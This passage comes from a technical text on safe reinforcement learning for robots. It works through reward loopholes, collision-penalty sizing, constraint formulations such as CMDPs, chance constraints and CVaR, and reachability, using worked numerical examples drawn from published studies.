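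The printed program calculates progress differently, as twice the robot's previous distance from the *start* minus twice the length of its last step. A robot that stands still 5 m from the start therefore earns 10 points at every step, as much as for reaching the goal. This may be only a printing error, but it creates the same kind of loophole as in the bicycle example.

Zhao and colleagues describe the final rewards but don't print them, so readers can't calculate their indifference points. They mention stronger penalties close to people, more weight on the goal as the robot approaches it, and a penalty for leaving the direct path. The path penalty depends on how the robot moves rather than on the outcome, so it would probably fail the shaping check. The second and third stages also use trial and error, since the language model changes the reward until the trained robot performs well. The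 feedback listed for those stages includes the success rate but not the collision rate, so it treats a collision and a timeout as equally bad.

### Rewards learned from preferences

A designer can also learn the reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SPLC* for a robot in a crowd, but they use fixed rules instead of human judgments. Each comparison is between two 15-step segments of recorded trips. If only one segment contains a collision, the other receives a preference of 0.9. Otherwise, the segment with more progress receives about 0.7. Time spent dangerously close to people shifts that figure by less than 0.1, so the segment with more progress is still preferred, however close the robot came to someone.

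A neural network then learns a reward from 2,000 such comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 0 depends on their total rewards R₁ and R₀:

P(1 preferred to 0) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₀))

They used the learned reward to train policies on recorded data with three standard algorithms, and tested each policy 500 times in simulation. These are the collision rates:

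| Algorithm | Handwritten reward | Reward from human labels | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 6.2% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| CQL | 63.6% | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| TD3BC | 13.0% | 7.0% | 7.4% |

With IQL, SPLC led to 27 collisions and the handwritten reward to 31, a difference that could easily be chance. With TD3BC, the reward from human labels led to slightly fewer collisions than SPLC, but its robot ran out of time on 30.8 per cent of trips, compared with 2.0 per cent for SPLC. SPLC's clearest advantage is consistency across the three algorithms. The handwritten reward led to ten times as many collisions with CQL as with IQL, so the same ranking of trips can produce robots that behave very differently. A TurtleBot4 robot trained with SPLC and IQL also reached its target among five real pedestrians without a collision, but the paper reports no success rate for real trips.

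SPLC's rules always put avoiding a collision ahead of progress, but the learned reward might not. Under the formula above, the 0.9 preference for avoiding a collision corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and the 0.7 preference for good progress to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the network reproduced these differences exactly, three segments of good progress would add 2.55, more than the 2.2 a collision subtracts. A robot that made progress for three segments and then crashed would score higher than one that never moved, so the reward would fail the preference check. The trained network's rewards may differ from this calculation because one function has to fit all the comparisons.

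The 0.9 therefore acts as a collision penalty, even though it looks like a degree of confidence. Raising it to 0.99 would increase the difference to 4.6, and raising it to 0.999 would increase it to 6.9. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too. Here, a designer could do so before training by calculating how many segments of progress would outweigh a crash.

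## How large must the penalty for a collision be?

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, its goal is 30 steps away, and a collision costs 20 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, driving to the goal has a return of −30. Driving into an obstacle one step away has a return of −21, so the optimal policy is to crash immediately. If the goal is N steps away and an obstacle is k steps away, crashing has the higher return whenever the penalty is below N − k. The penalty here must therefore exceed 29, and it would have to be larger if the goal were farther away.

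With this fault, the robot prefers a guaranteed collision, whereas many published rewards make it accept too much risk of one. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this effect with a simulated pendulum that must stay upright. The episode ended when the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians. Combined with a cost at every step, this rule created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to avoid further costs. The study suggests a penalty for termination, an "alive bonus" for every step before it, or rewards that are never negative.

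An alive bonus is a penalty in another form. If the robot earns b points per step until the episode ends at step T, the bonuses add up to

b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ b/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same for every trip. The second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) at the end of the episode, which is 100 points for b = 1 and γ = 0.99. It applies however the episode ends, even at the goal, so if the goal is worth only 10 points, the robot earns more by driving around near it until time runs out.

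The standard simulated robots receive different rewards on the step that ends an episode. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), its version of the running robot HalfCheetah loses 1 point, the four-legged Go1 receives zero, and the four-legged Ant still receives its alive bonus of 1, minus small penalties for effort and contact. The same algorithm may therefore seem more or less cautious depending on the robot. Software can also add bias. *DERAIL* (2020) describes imitation-learning programs that wrongly give every final state a value of zero, so the robot ends episodes early if the learned rewards are negative and prolongs them if they are positive. It includes two tiny test tasks, one with a reward of +1 per step and one with −1, and a biased program does well on one and badly on the other.

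### Three ways to treat a collision

If the episode ends at a collision, nothing that would have happened afterward affects what the robot learns. The robot incurs the penalty, loses all later rewards, and gets no practice at recovering.

The designer can also let the episode continue and deduct points for every step in contact. The robot then learns to back away from a wall, but it may still choose contact when avoiding it would lose more points. If brushing past the corner of a shelf takes two steps at 5 points each and the detour takes 15 extra steps at 1 point each, the best policy is to hit the shelf. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that some designers subtract a constant from the reward during a violation, while others replace the whole reward with the penalty. The difference matters when the robot earns more reward during a violation than the penalty deducts. A robot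 that earns 3 points of progress per step while scraping along a wall still gains 1 point per step if a penalty of 2 is subtracted, but loses 2 if the penalty replaces the reward.

Finally, the robot can enter an absorbing failure state where it loses C points at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, prove that early termination can replace a constraint. They start with a problem that limits total cost, end the episode as soon as the robot exceeds the limit, and give a fixed reward for ending that way. If this reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the constrained problem. Termination can also reduce exploration, because the learner doesn't have to explore states it should never visit. But an untrained policy exceeds the limit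 early in every episode, so it visits only a small region around the start. They add a network that summarises recent experience to help the policy generalise to states it has seldom visited.

### Constraints as Terminations

Legged robots have so many limits that a beginner breaks at least one of them almost all the time. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, therefore replace certain termination with a probability δ of termination. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, maximises

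E[ Σₜ ( Πₜ′≤ₜ γ(1 − δₜ′) ) rₜ ]

where the product runs over all steps up to t. Each violation scales down the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The simulation itself carries on, so the learner still sees what happens next and can learn to recover.

For each constraint i, δ depends on the size of the violation, cᵢ:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(cᵢ / cᵢ_max, 1)

Here cᵢ_max is a moving average of the largest violation in recent training data, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows. If a motor's limit is 3 N·m and the largest recent excess is 1 N·m, a torque of 3.5 N·m gives a termination probability of half pᵢ. As the robot improves, cᵢ_max shrinks, so smaller violations receive the full probability.

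The effective penalty is a share of the robot's future reward. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the future reward is about 99 points. One step at δ = 0.25 removes a quarter of that, or about 25 points, and violating the constraint at every step leaves a total of less than 3. The designer doesn't have to match the penalty to the scale of the rewards, but the rewards must not be negative. If every step lost a point, scaling down the future reward would reduce the robot's losses, and it would learn to seek out violations. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero. The penalty also shrinks when the robot has little future reward left to lose, so the method deters violations least where the task is going badly.

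Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set pᵢ to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a more complicated constrained method, and earned more reward. When every violation ended the episode, as in Sun and colleagues' approach, the robot earned no reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute this to the robot always breaking some constraint at first and so never receiving a useful signal.

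They then ran the trained policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. Most failures were on stairs taken sideways, where it often did not move. A version that expressed the walking task itself as a constraint succeeded in 90.6 per cent of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7 per cent of the time. These figures do not include a collision rate. The robot received its map of the terrain from external motion-capture cameras, so errors in perception played little part.

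### A penalty large enough for any task

The 30-step example needed a penalty of 29 because of where its goal and obstacle were. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a penalty that is sufficient wherever the goal and obstacle are. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that once a failure has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. For the cart, H is 10 because it can stop from 2 m/s in ten steps of 0.1 s, so a collision that braking can't prevent must happen before then.

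On failure, the robot enters an absorbing state that costs C per step. After an unsafe action, the best it can hope for is to earn r_max for H steps and then pay C forever:

return after an unsafe action ≤ [ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the robot can avoid failure forever. At worst, it earns r_min at every step:

return after a safe action ≥ r_min / (1 − γ)

Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the first bound is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

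C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, this becomes C > 1/γᴴ − 1:

| Steps to failure, H | C per step, γ = 0.99 | One-off penalty, γ = 0.99 | C per step, γ = 0.9 | One-off penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.69 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 22 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 193 | 1,930 |

The penalty must be much larger for γ = 0.9 because it has to outweigh rewards that the robot collects before the failure, and a lower γ discounts that failure more heavily. A failure 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its full weight at γ = 0.99 but only 12 per cent at γ = 0.9. The required C grows exponentially with H, which is why the values in the last row are so extreme.

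The formula often gives a larger penalty than a particular task needs, since it compares the best imaginable unsafe trip with the worst imaginable safe one. In the 30-step example with γ = 0.99, a one-off penalty of just over 25 would be enough, but the formula gives 101 because it covers the case where the robot would otherwise lose a point per step forever.

Thomas and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this result. It learns a model of the robot's motion, predicts ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, after removing the alive bonuses, which would have encouraged safety by themselves. The algorithm performed as well as or better than algorithms without a model, with a fraction of the safety violations. Some violations remained because the proof requires predictions that always include the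 true next state, which a learned model can't guarantee.

### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask when a penalised problem has exactly the same solutions as one that forbids failure. Their answer depends on *viability*. A state is viable if some way of controlling the robot from there avoids failure forever, and the set of these states is the *viability kernel*. For the cart, the kernel consists of the states with h ≥ 0, where full braking still stops it in time.

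From a viable state, a safe policy never pays the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, p. From a state outside the kernel, every policy pays it eventually. If failure takes at most T steps and the highest reward available outside the kernel is R, then

V(s) ≤ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ

The right-hand side falls steadily as p grows, while the values of safe policies inside the kernel do not change. At some finite p, leaving the kernel becomes worse than staying in it from every viable state, so the optimal policy never leaves. Increasing the penalty further changes nothing, because the optimal policy never incurs it. The result requires the time limit T because discounting would give almost no weight to a failure that the robot could postpone indefinitely.

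Calculating the smallest sufficient penalty is usually impractical. Massiani and colleagues' formula for a threshold requires the longest possible time to failure, the highest reward outside the kernel and the lowest value that a safe policy can achieve inside it. Engineers seldom know where the kernel ends, and finding the lowest safe value means solving the constrained problem, which they were using the penalty to avoid.

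They do solve one example exactly. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while falling and breaks on landing. Rewards t seconds away have a weight of e^(−t/τ), so a small τ makes the robot short-sighted. With a 1 m shelf, a speed of 0.2 m/s and a fall of 1 s, their formula requires a penalty above 4.4 for τ = 1 s. For τ = 0.2 s, the penalty must exceed 59 because the robot gives so little weight to a crash 1 s away. For τ = 100 s, the threshold is 5.9, higher than for τ = 1 s, because the robot gives almost full weight to the 5 s of losses along the shelf. The 30-step robot has the same problem.

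The required penalty also depends on the task's rewards. For a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, Massiani and colleagues calculated the penalty needed under several rewards, with γ = 0.6. If the satellite earned 1 point only when it was at the right height with no vertical speed, any penalty above zero was enough. If it earned the point near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because it could collect points while already moving too fast to be saved. A reward that deducted points for speed and thrust needed a penalty of 136, because it gave low rewards in some states from which the satellite could still avoid failure.

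They also recommend penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. A designer could apply the penalty when h becomes negative instead of when the cart hits the obstacle. This reduces the delay before the penalty to one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the required C then falls from 1.9 to 0.11. But the designer has to know the braking distance, as with a safety filter.

### What a very large penalty does to learning

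The theorem describes the optimal policy, not how a learner finds it, so it does not justify setting the penalty at, say, a million. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and that their proof no longer applies when a neural network only approximates the values. A 1 per cent error in estimating a penalty of a million is 10,000 points, which would hide any difference between a good route and a bad one.

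Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), also change the problem by rewarding the policy for keeping its actions random, so every action keeps some probability, including the unsafe ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained problem exactly. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the policy's most likely action is the same as in the constrained problem, so the engineer can have the robot always take its most likely action.

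Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared violation penalties of 1 and 1,000, both with SAC. One simulated vehicle followed a winding path that left its permitted lane, and a simulated drone flew a vertical loop that rose above a ceiling. They also tested their own method, which knows the equations of motion and corrects any action that would make recovery impossible. Each result covers 10,000 episodes:

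| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1,000 | Corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: safe episodes | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle: sideways error | 0.53 m | 1.11 m | 0.53 m |
| Drone: safe episodes | 47.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Drone: position error | 1.00 m | 1.14 m | 0.59 m |

The large penalty made both robots safe or nearly safe, but the vehicle's error doubled. The method with corrected actions was just as safe and followed the path as closely as the unsafe policy did, so safety did not require the larger error. The heavily penalised learner had apparently learned a policy that was safe but far from optimal.

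The right size also varies between tasks. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports that reducing the penalty weight to a tenth led to violations in 26 per cent of episodes in one pole-balancing test and 56 per cent in another. Multiplying it by ten cut the return on drone tasks by 44 to 61 per cent. An algorithm can also adjust the weight during training. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a learned weight that settled at 2.29 was safer than a fixed weight of 4.

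### Estimating the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that works, so as not to slow learning more than necessary. They study tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their penalty is

(R_max − R_min) · D/K

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D, the *diameter*, is the largest number of steps that an episode can take on average, from any state and under any policy that eventually ends it. K, the *controllability*, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when outcomes are certain and approaches 0 as they become random.

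In their smallest example, each step has a reward of −1. One action leads to the unsafe state in one step, and the other leads to the goal in two. With no extra penalty, the returns are −1 and −2, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. The formula gives 1 × 2/1 = 2, and the safe route is best once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

The formula gives the smallest penalty only if the designer wants a single penalty that works for every task with rewards in that range. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are. This can't be true in general, because a robot that earns 1 point at a nearby goal and loses almost nothing per step does best by going to the goal, even with no penalty for failure.

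D and K are hard to measure, so the algorithm sets the penalty from the learner's value estimates. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest values seen so far. If they are 0.8 and −1.5, the penalty is 2.3. When random slips keep taking the robot into danger, the lowest value falls and the penalty grows. But it never shrinks, so one bad estimate early in training can leave it too high.

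They first tested this on a small grid with a patch of lava. The robot earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a quarter of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. They averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the small ones led the robot into the lava and the large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty was a good compromise between safety and fast learning, and it grew when they made random actions more frequent.

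In a harder test, a simulated robot had to steer around several hazards, with ten runs per method. Every collision ended the episode and gave the standard learner a reward of −1. That learner and two constrained methods, both with a cost limit of zero, made quick progress towards the goal but often crashed. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show the failure rates only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Their comparison with the standard learner mostly shows that −1 was too small a penalty.

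### When every useful action is risky

The proofs by Thomas and colleagues and by Massiani and colleagues assume that outcomes are certain, so that each action is either safe or not. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes. Suppose that after a safe action the robot can keep its total risk of failure below p, while an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with a probability of at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition becomes

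C > (1 − qγᴴ)/(qγᴴ − p)

With p = 0 and q = 1, this is the earlier formula. With γ = 0.99, H = 20, q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, C must be above 1.5, equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 150 instead of 22. If p is 0.3, the one-off penalty rises to about 540. If p is 0.41 or more, the denominator is negative and the method gives no sufficient penalty at all. Unsafe actions must therefore be clearly riskier than safe ones. (Thomas and colleagues remark that q can't exceed p, which would make the condition impossible to meet. But that is true only if some action's risk is right at the threshold, with no gap between safe and unsafe actions.)

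The coarse cart model has no such gap. When one brake command in ten fails, every route to the unloading point ends with a brake command whose failure causes a collision, so no route has a risk below 10 per cent, whatever the penalty. From rest half a metre away, with a collision penalty of P, setting off has a value of 6.2 − 0.09P and staying put has a value of −10, so the two are equal at P = 180. The cart sets off and crashes on one trip in ten if the penalty is smaller than this, and never moves if it is larger.

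Whether the stationary cart counts as a success depends on the definition of safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it has the lowest probability of failure among policies that eventually end the episode. By that definition, the cart that sets off is safe, even though it crashes on one trip in ten. If safety means never failing, only the cart that stays put is safe. A machine that can't stop safely, such as a drone in gusty wind, may have no policy that never fails. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would then harm performance, since even the best policy sometimes incurs the penalty and any increase in it can change how that policy behaves. They suggest limiting the probability of failure instead.

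## What exactly does a safety constraint require?

A limit on the probability of failure is one of several constraints that a designer can add to an MDP. These constraints restrict different quantities and account for chance differently, so two robots can satisfy limits that look equally strict and still be dangerous in very different ways.

A *constrained MDP* (CMDP) adds a second signal to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. At each step the robot incurs a cost c(s, a) as well as earning a reward. The cost might be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The designer also chooses a limit ℓ and a discount factor γ_c for the cost, which need not equal the one for the reward. The problem is then

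maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ℓ

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Because the cost is not part of the reward, no amount of progress can make up for exceeding the limit. Below the limit, cost doesn't matter. With a limit of 0.05, a policy that averages 0.05 is preferred to one that averages 0.01 if it earns even slightly more reward.

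The expectation also averages over starting states. Suppose one cart trip in 20 starts 1.0 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s with the unreliable brakes, and 19 per cent of those trips end in a collision. If no other trips do, the overall collision rate is 0.95 per cent, which satisfies a limit of 1 per cent.

A constraint can make it optimal to choose at random, which never beats the best fixed rule in an ordinary MDP. Suppose the coarse cart is at rest half a metre from the obstacle. Setting off has a value of 5.3 and a 10 per cent risk of collision, while staying put has a value of −10. If the limit on collision risk is 5 per cent, a fixed rule has to stay put. A cart that tosses a coin at the start of each trip, and sets off only on heads, collides on 5 per cent of trips and averages −2.35. It satisfies the constraint, although each trip on which it moves still has a 10 per cent risk of collision.

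### The kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. The table merges those that differ only in detail and adds one, a limit on tail risk. C is the total cost of an episode, discounted or not, and cₜ is the cost at step t.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ ℓ |
| Chance constraint | P(sₜ is unsafe at some step t) ≤ δ |
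| Almost-sure limit on total cost | P(C ≤ ℓ) = 1 |
| Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ ℓₜ for every t |
| Almost-sure cost per step | P(cₜ ≤ ℓₜ) = 1 for every t |
| Tail-risk limit | Average of C over the worst 1 − β of episodes ≤ ℓ |

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 allows the coarse cart to set off from half a metre. With δ = 0.05, the cart may do so only if it uses the coin, and an almost-sure ban on collisions never allows it to set off. Wachi and colleagues point out that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward.

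The per-step limits ℓₜ can change during an episode, as a speed limit does along a road. The rule that slows an industrial robot as a person approaches has this form, and so does a filter that blocks any action leading out of the safe set. A limit on the *expected* cost per step is much weaker. If a robot has an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe at each of 500 steps, it satisfies a per-step limit of 0.01 but has only a 0.7 per cent chance of finishing the episode without a violation.

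About half of the methods in the survey's list limit the expected total cost, largely for convenience. Costs add up over time as rewards do, so the total has its own value function and Bellman equation, and a learner can estimate it with the same tools it uses for the return.

### Equal averages, different dangers

Suppose robot A has exactly one unsafe step in 5 per cent of its episodes and none in the rest. Robot B has 50 unsafe steps in 0.1 per cent of its episodes and none in the rest. Both average 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, so either both meet a given limit on expected cost or both exceed it.

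| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Episodes with any violation | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 5 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% | 1 | 50 |
| Highest cost in any episode | 1 | 50 |

A chance constraint of 1 per cent accepts B and rejects A, while an almost-sure limit of 10 unsafe steps does the reverse. Which robot is more dangerous depends on what counts as an unsafe step. If it means hitting someone, A hurts people on one trip in 20. If it means driving slightly too close, A's unsafe steps are trivial, while B's 50 in a row might mean that it has lost control.

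The tail-risk limit is meant to catch rare but severe episodes like B's. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, define the usual measure, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), as

CVaR_β(C) = E[ C | C ≥ VaR_β(C) ]

where VaR_β(C) is the cost that a fraction β of episodes do not exceed. With β = 0.95, the measure should be the average over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. At this level it still can't separate A from B, because B's disasters are rare enough to be diluted by ordinary trips. The designer has to look at the worst 1 per cent or less, and data soon run out there. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the worst 0.1 per cent is a single episode.

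The formula can also give the wrong value when many episodes have the same cost. For robot A, 95 per cent of episodes have zero cost, so VaR₀.₉₅ is zero. Every episode then meets the condition C ≥ 0, and the formula gives the average over all episodes, 0.05, instead of the correct value of 1. Enwerem and colleagues avoid such ties by smoothing the recorded costs into a continuous distribution. They add the measure to the learner's loss as a weighted penalty rather than setting a limit on it.

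Limiting CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, to ℓ implies a chance constraint that at most 5 per cent of episodes cost more than ℓ. If more did, all of the worst 5 per cent would cost more than ℓ, and so would their average. If the only cost is 1 for a collision that ends the episode, a CVaR limit adds nothing to a limit on the probability of collision. For example, requiring an average of at most 0.5 over the worst 5 per cent means that at most 2.5 per cent of all episodes may end in a collision.

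### What a budget of 25 permits

Much published work on constrained learning uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A typical episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step on which the robot touches or enters a hazard adds a cost of 1. The usual limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode.

A robot within this limit may be unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps. It may touch a hazard 25 times in every episode, or it may spend one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard and avoid hazards in the other 39. The limit makes sense for comparing algorithms, because it leaves room for a trade-off between speed and caution, but it would be a strange requirement for a robot near people. When a paper reports that a policy "satisfies the constraint" on such a benchmark, the policy may still have caused collisions.

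Discounting makes a budget even harder to interpret. With γ_c = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps in a row at the start of an episode have a discounted cost of about 22. If the same 25 steps start at step 500, their discounted cost is about 0.15. A long violation late in the episode therefore barely counts toward a limit on discounted cost, and the limit can no longer be read as a number of unsafe steps.

If a collision ends the episode and has a cost of 1, the undiscounted total cost is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of a collision. The expected-cost limit and the chance constraint are then the same, and ℓ = 0.001 means at most one collision per thousand trips on average.

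### Turning a chance constraint into a cumulative one

Episodes often continue after the first violation, because unsafe states include those such as being within 10 cm of an obstacle. A chance constraint is then awkward to learn from, since it gives only one pass-or-fail result per episode and doesn't show which step caused a failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, shows how to estimate a policy gradient directly from this result, but in practice learning tended to stall when using it.

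Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, replace the chance constraint with a stricter limit on total cost. Let uₜ be 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state at step t and 0 otherwise, for steps 0 to T. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So

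P(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step t) = E[ Σ uₜ ]

If the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most δ, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. To keep that probability within 5 per cent over a 500-step episode, the robot may average up to 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, or 0.0001 per step.

Robot A meets this limit exactly, and its violation rate is exactly 5 per cent, so for A the converted limit is no stricter than the chance constraint. The converted limit is much stricter when violations last for many steps. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of a violation that lasts 50 steps averages 0.5 unsafe steps. Its chance of a violation is a fifth of what the chance constraint allows, but it exceeds the converted limit tenfold.

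This also affects whether the converted problem has a solution. Paternain and colleagues show that a solution exists if some policy stays safe throughout the episode with probability at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). In the example, that probability is 99.99 per cent, although the designer asked for only 95. The condition is this strict because it has to cover violations that last the whole episode. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as robot A shows.

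### What discounting does to the guarantee

Most learning algorithms discount costs, and the conversion then weakens. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* works out by how much. The discounted constraint allows δ/(T + 1) per step on average, with the same weights on both sides:

E[ Σ γᵗuₜ ] ≤ δ/(T + 1) × Σ γᵗ

Every weight γᵗ is at least γᵀ, the weight of the last step. Dividing by γᵀ therefore gives an upper bound on the undiscounted count:

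P(unsafe at some step) ≤ E[ Σ uₜ ] ≤ γ⁻ᵀ E[ Σ γᵗuₜ ] ≤ δκ

where

κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / [ (T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ ]

Without discounting, κ is 1 and the earlier result returns. For 500 steps and a target of 5 per cent, the bound comes to:

| Discount factor | Bound on the probability of a violation | Discounted budget that would restore 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 6.5% | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 150% | 0.00033 |

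A probability can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bound gives no information at γ = 0.99. The weakness is in the constraint itself, not just the proof. The total discounted budget is about 0.0099, and a single unsafe step at step 459 or later adds less than that to the discounted total. A robot that is certain to hit something once in the last 41 steps of every episode would therefore satisfy the constraint.

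The designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the budget by κ, as in the last column. This makes the constraint very strict early in an episode. At γ = 0.99, it would allow an unsafe first step in only about one episode in 3,000.

The robots in the study were trained with γ = 0.99. Episodes lasted 500 steps for a humanoid with a target of 10 per cent, and 1,000 steps for a small drone with a target of 5 per cent. The formula gives a bound of about 300 per cent for the humanoid and more than 11,000 per cent for the drone. A probability bound above 100 per cent rules nothing out, so the conversion does not show that the robots were safe, though they may well have been. The paper acknowledges that its probabilistic guarantees are loose compared with the safety the robots achieved, and reports that discounting worked better in practice.

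For tasks with no fixed end, Paternain and colleagues prove a similar result. If the discounted number of unsafe steps is at most γᵀδ on average, the robot stays safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee doesn't cover later steps, and the limit shrinks exponentially as T grows. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.018 for 100 steps and 0.00033 for 500.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

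An almost-sure limit on total cost applies to each episode separately, so a low-cost episode can't make up for one that exceeds the limit. To respect such a limit, the robot has to track how much of its budget is left. Suppose it may spend at most three steps per episode in a marked zone, and a shortcut through the zone takes two. It should take the shortcut if it has all three steps left, but go around if it has only one. Its position is the same in both cases, so it can't choose the right action from position alone.

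Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues solved this in 2022 with a method called Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget η to the state. This is state augmentation again, as with a queue of delayed commands. Wachi and colleagues give the update rule:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ_c, with η₀ = ℓ

The robot subtracts the cost it has just incurred and divides the remainder by the discount factor, which expresses the remaining budget in the units of the next step. Because costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero stays below zero. The total therefore stays within ℓ exactly when η is zero or more at the end of the episode. This is equivalent to requiring that the cost at each step be no larger than the budget left at that step, cₜ ≤ ηₜ.

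Sauté RL then replaces the robot's ordinary reward with a large penalty at every step once η is negative. A standard learning algorithm can train on the enlarged problem without modification. According to the survey's table, the method guarantees safety only after training has converged.

Discounting makes an unspent budget grow. With γ_c = 0.99, a budget of 3 becomes 8.2 after 100 steps without cost, which would allow eight unsafe steps in a row when the designer may have intended three. If the limit is meant to count actual violations, γ_c should be 1.

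Wachi and colleagues use the same rule to show that a limit on total cost can be rewritten as a limit on each step, whether the limit applies to expected cost or must hold almost surely. They conclude that the two per-step forms are the most general in their catalogue. However, the designer cannot write down the new limits in advance, because they depend on the cost the robot has already accumulated. In the almost-sure case, the limits become usable once η is part of the state.

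An almost-sure limit also requires a policy that can meet it. If the limit allows no collisions, no policy can meet it and still get the cart with unreliable brakes to the unloading point, however well the cart tracks its budget.

### Reachability: the worst margin still to come

So far every cost has depended on the current state, and a cost that begins at contact begins too late. *Reachability* analysis gives each state a value that depends on its future. Let g(s) be any measure of safety that is negative in unsafe states, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle. The reachability value V(s) is the lowest g that the robot will meet from s onwards if it does its best to stay safe. It satisfies a Bellman equation in which a minimum replaces the usual sum:

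V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ min V(s′) }

The inner minimum is over the next states s′ that disturbances could cause after action a. The maximum selects the safest action, and the outer minimum takes the worse of present and future safety. If V(s) is negative, some disturbance can cause a violation whatever the robot does.

For the cart, take g to be the plain gap d, and let it become negative if the cart runs past the obstacle's position. The safest action is always full braking, which uses up v²/4 metres, so

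V(d, v) = d − v²/4

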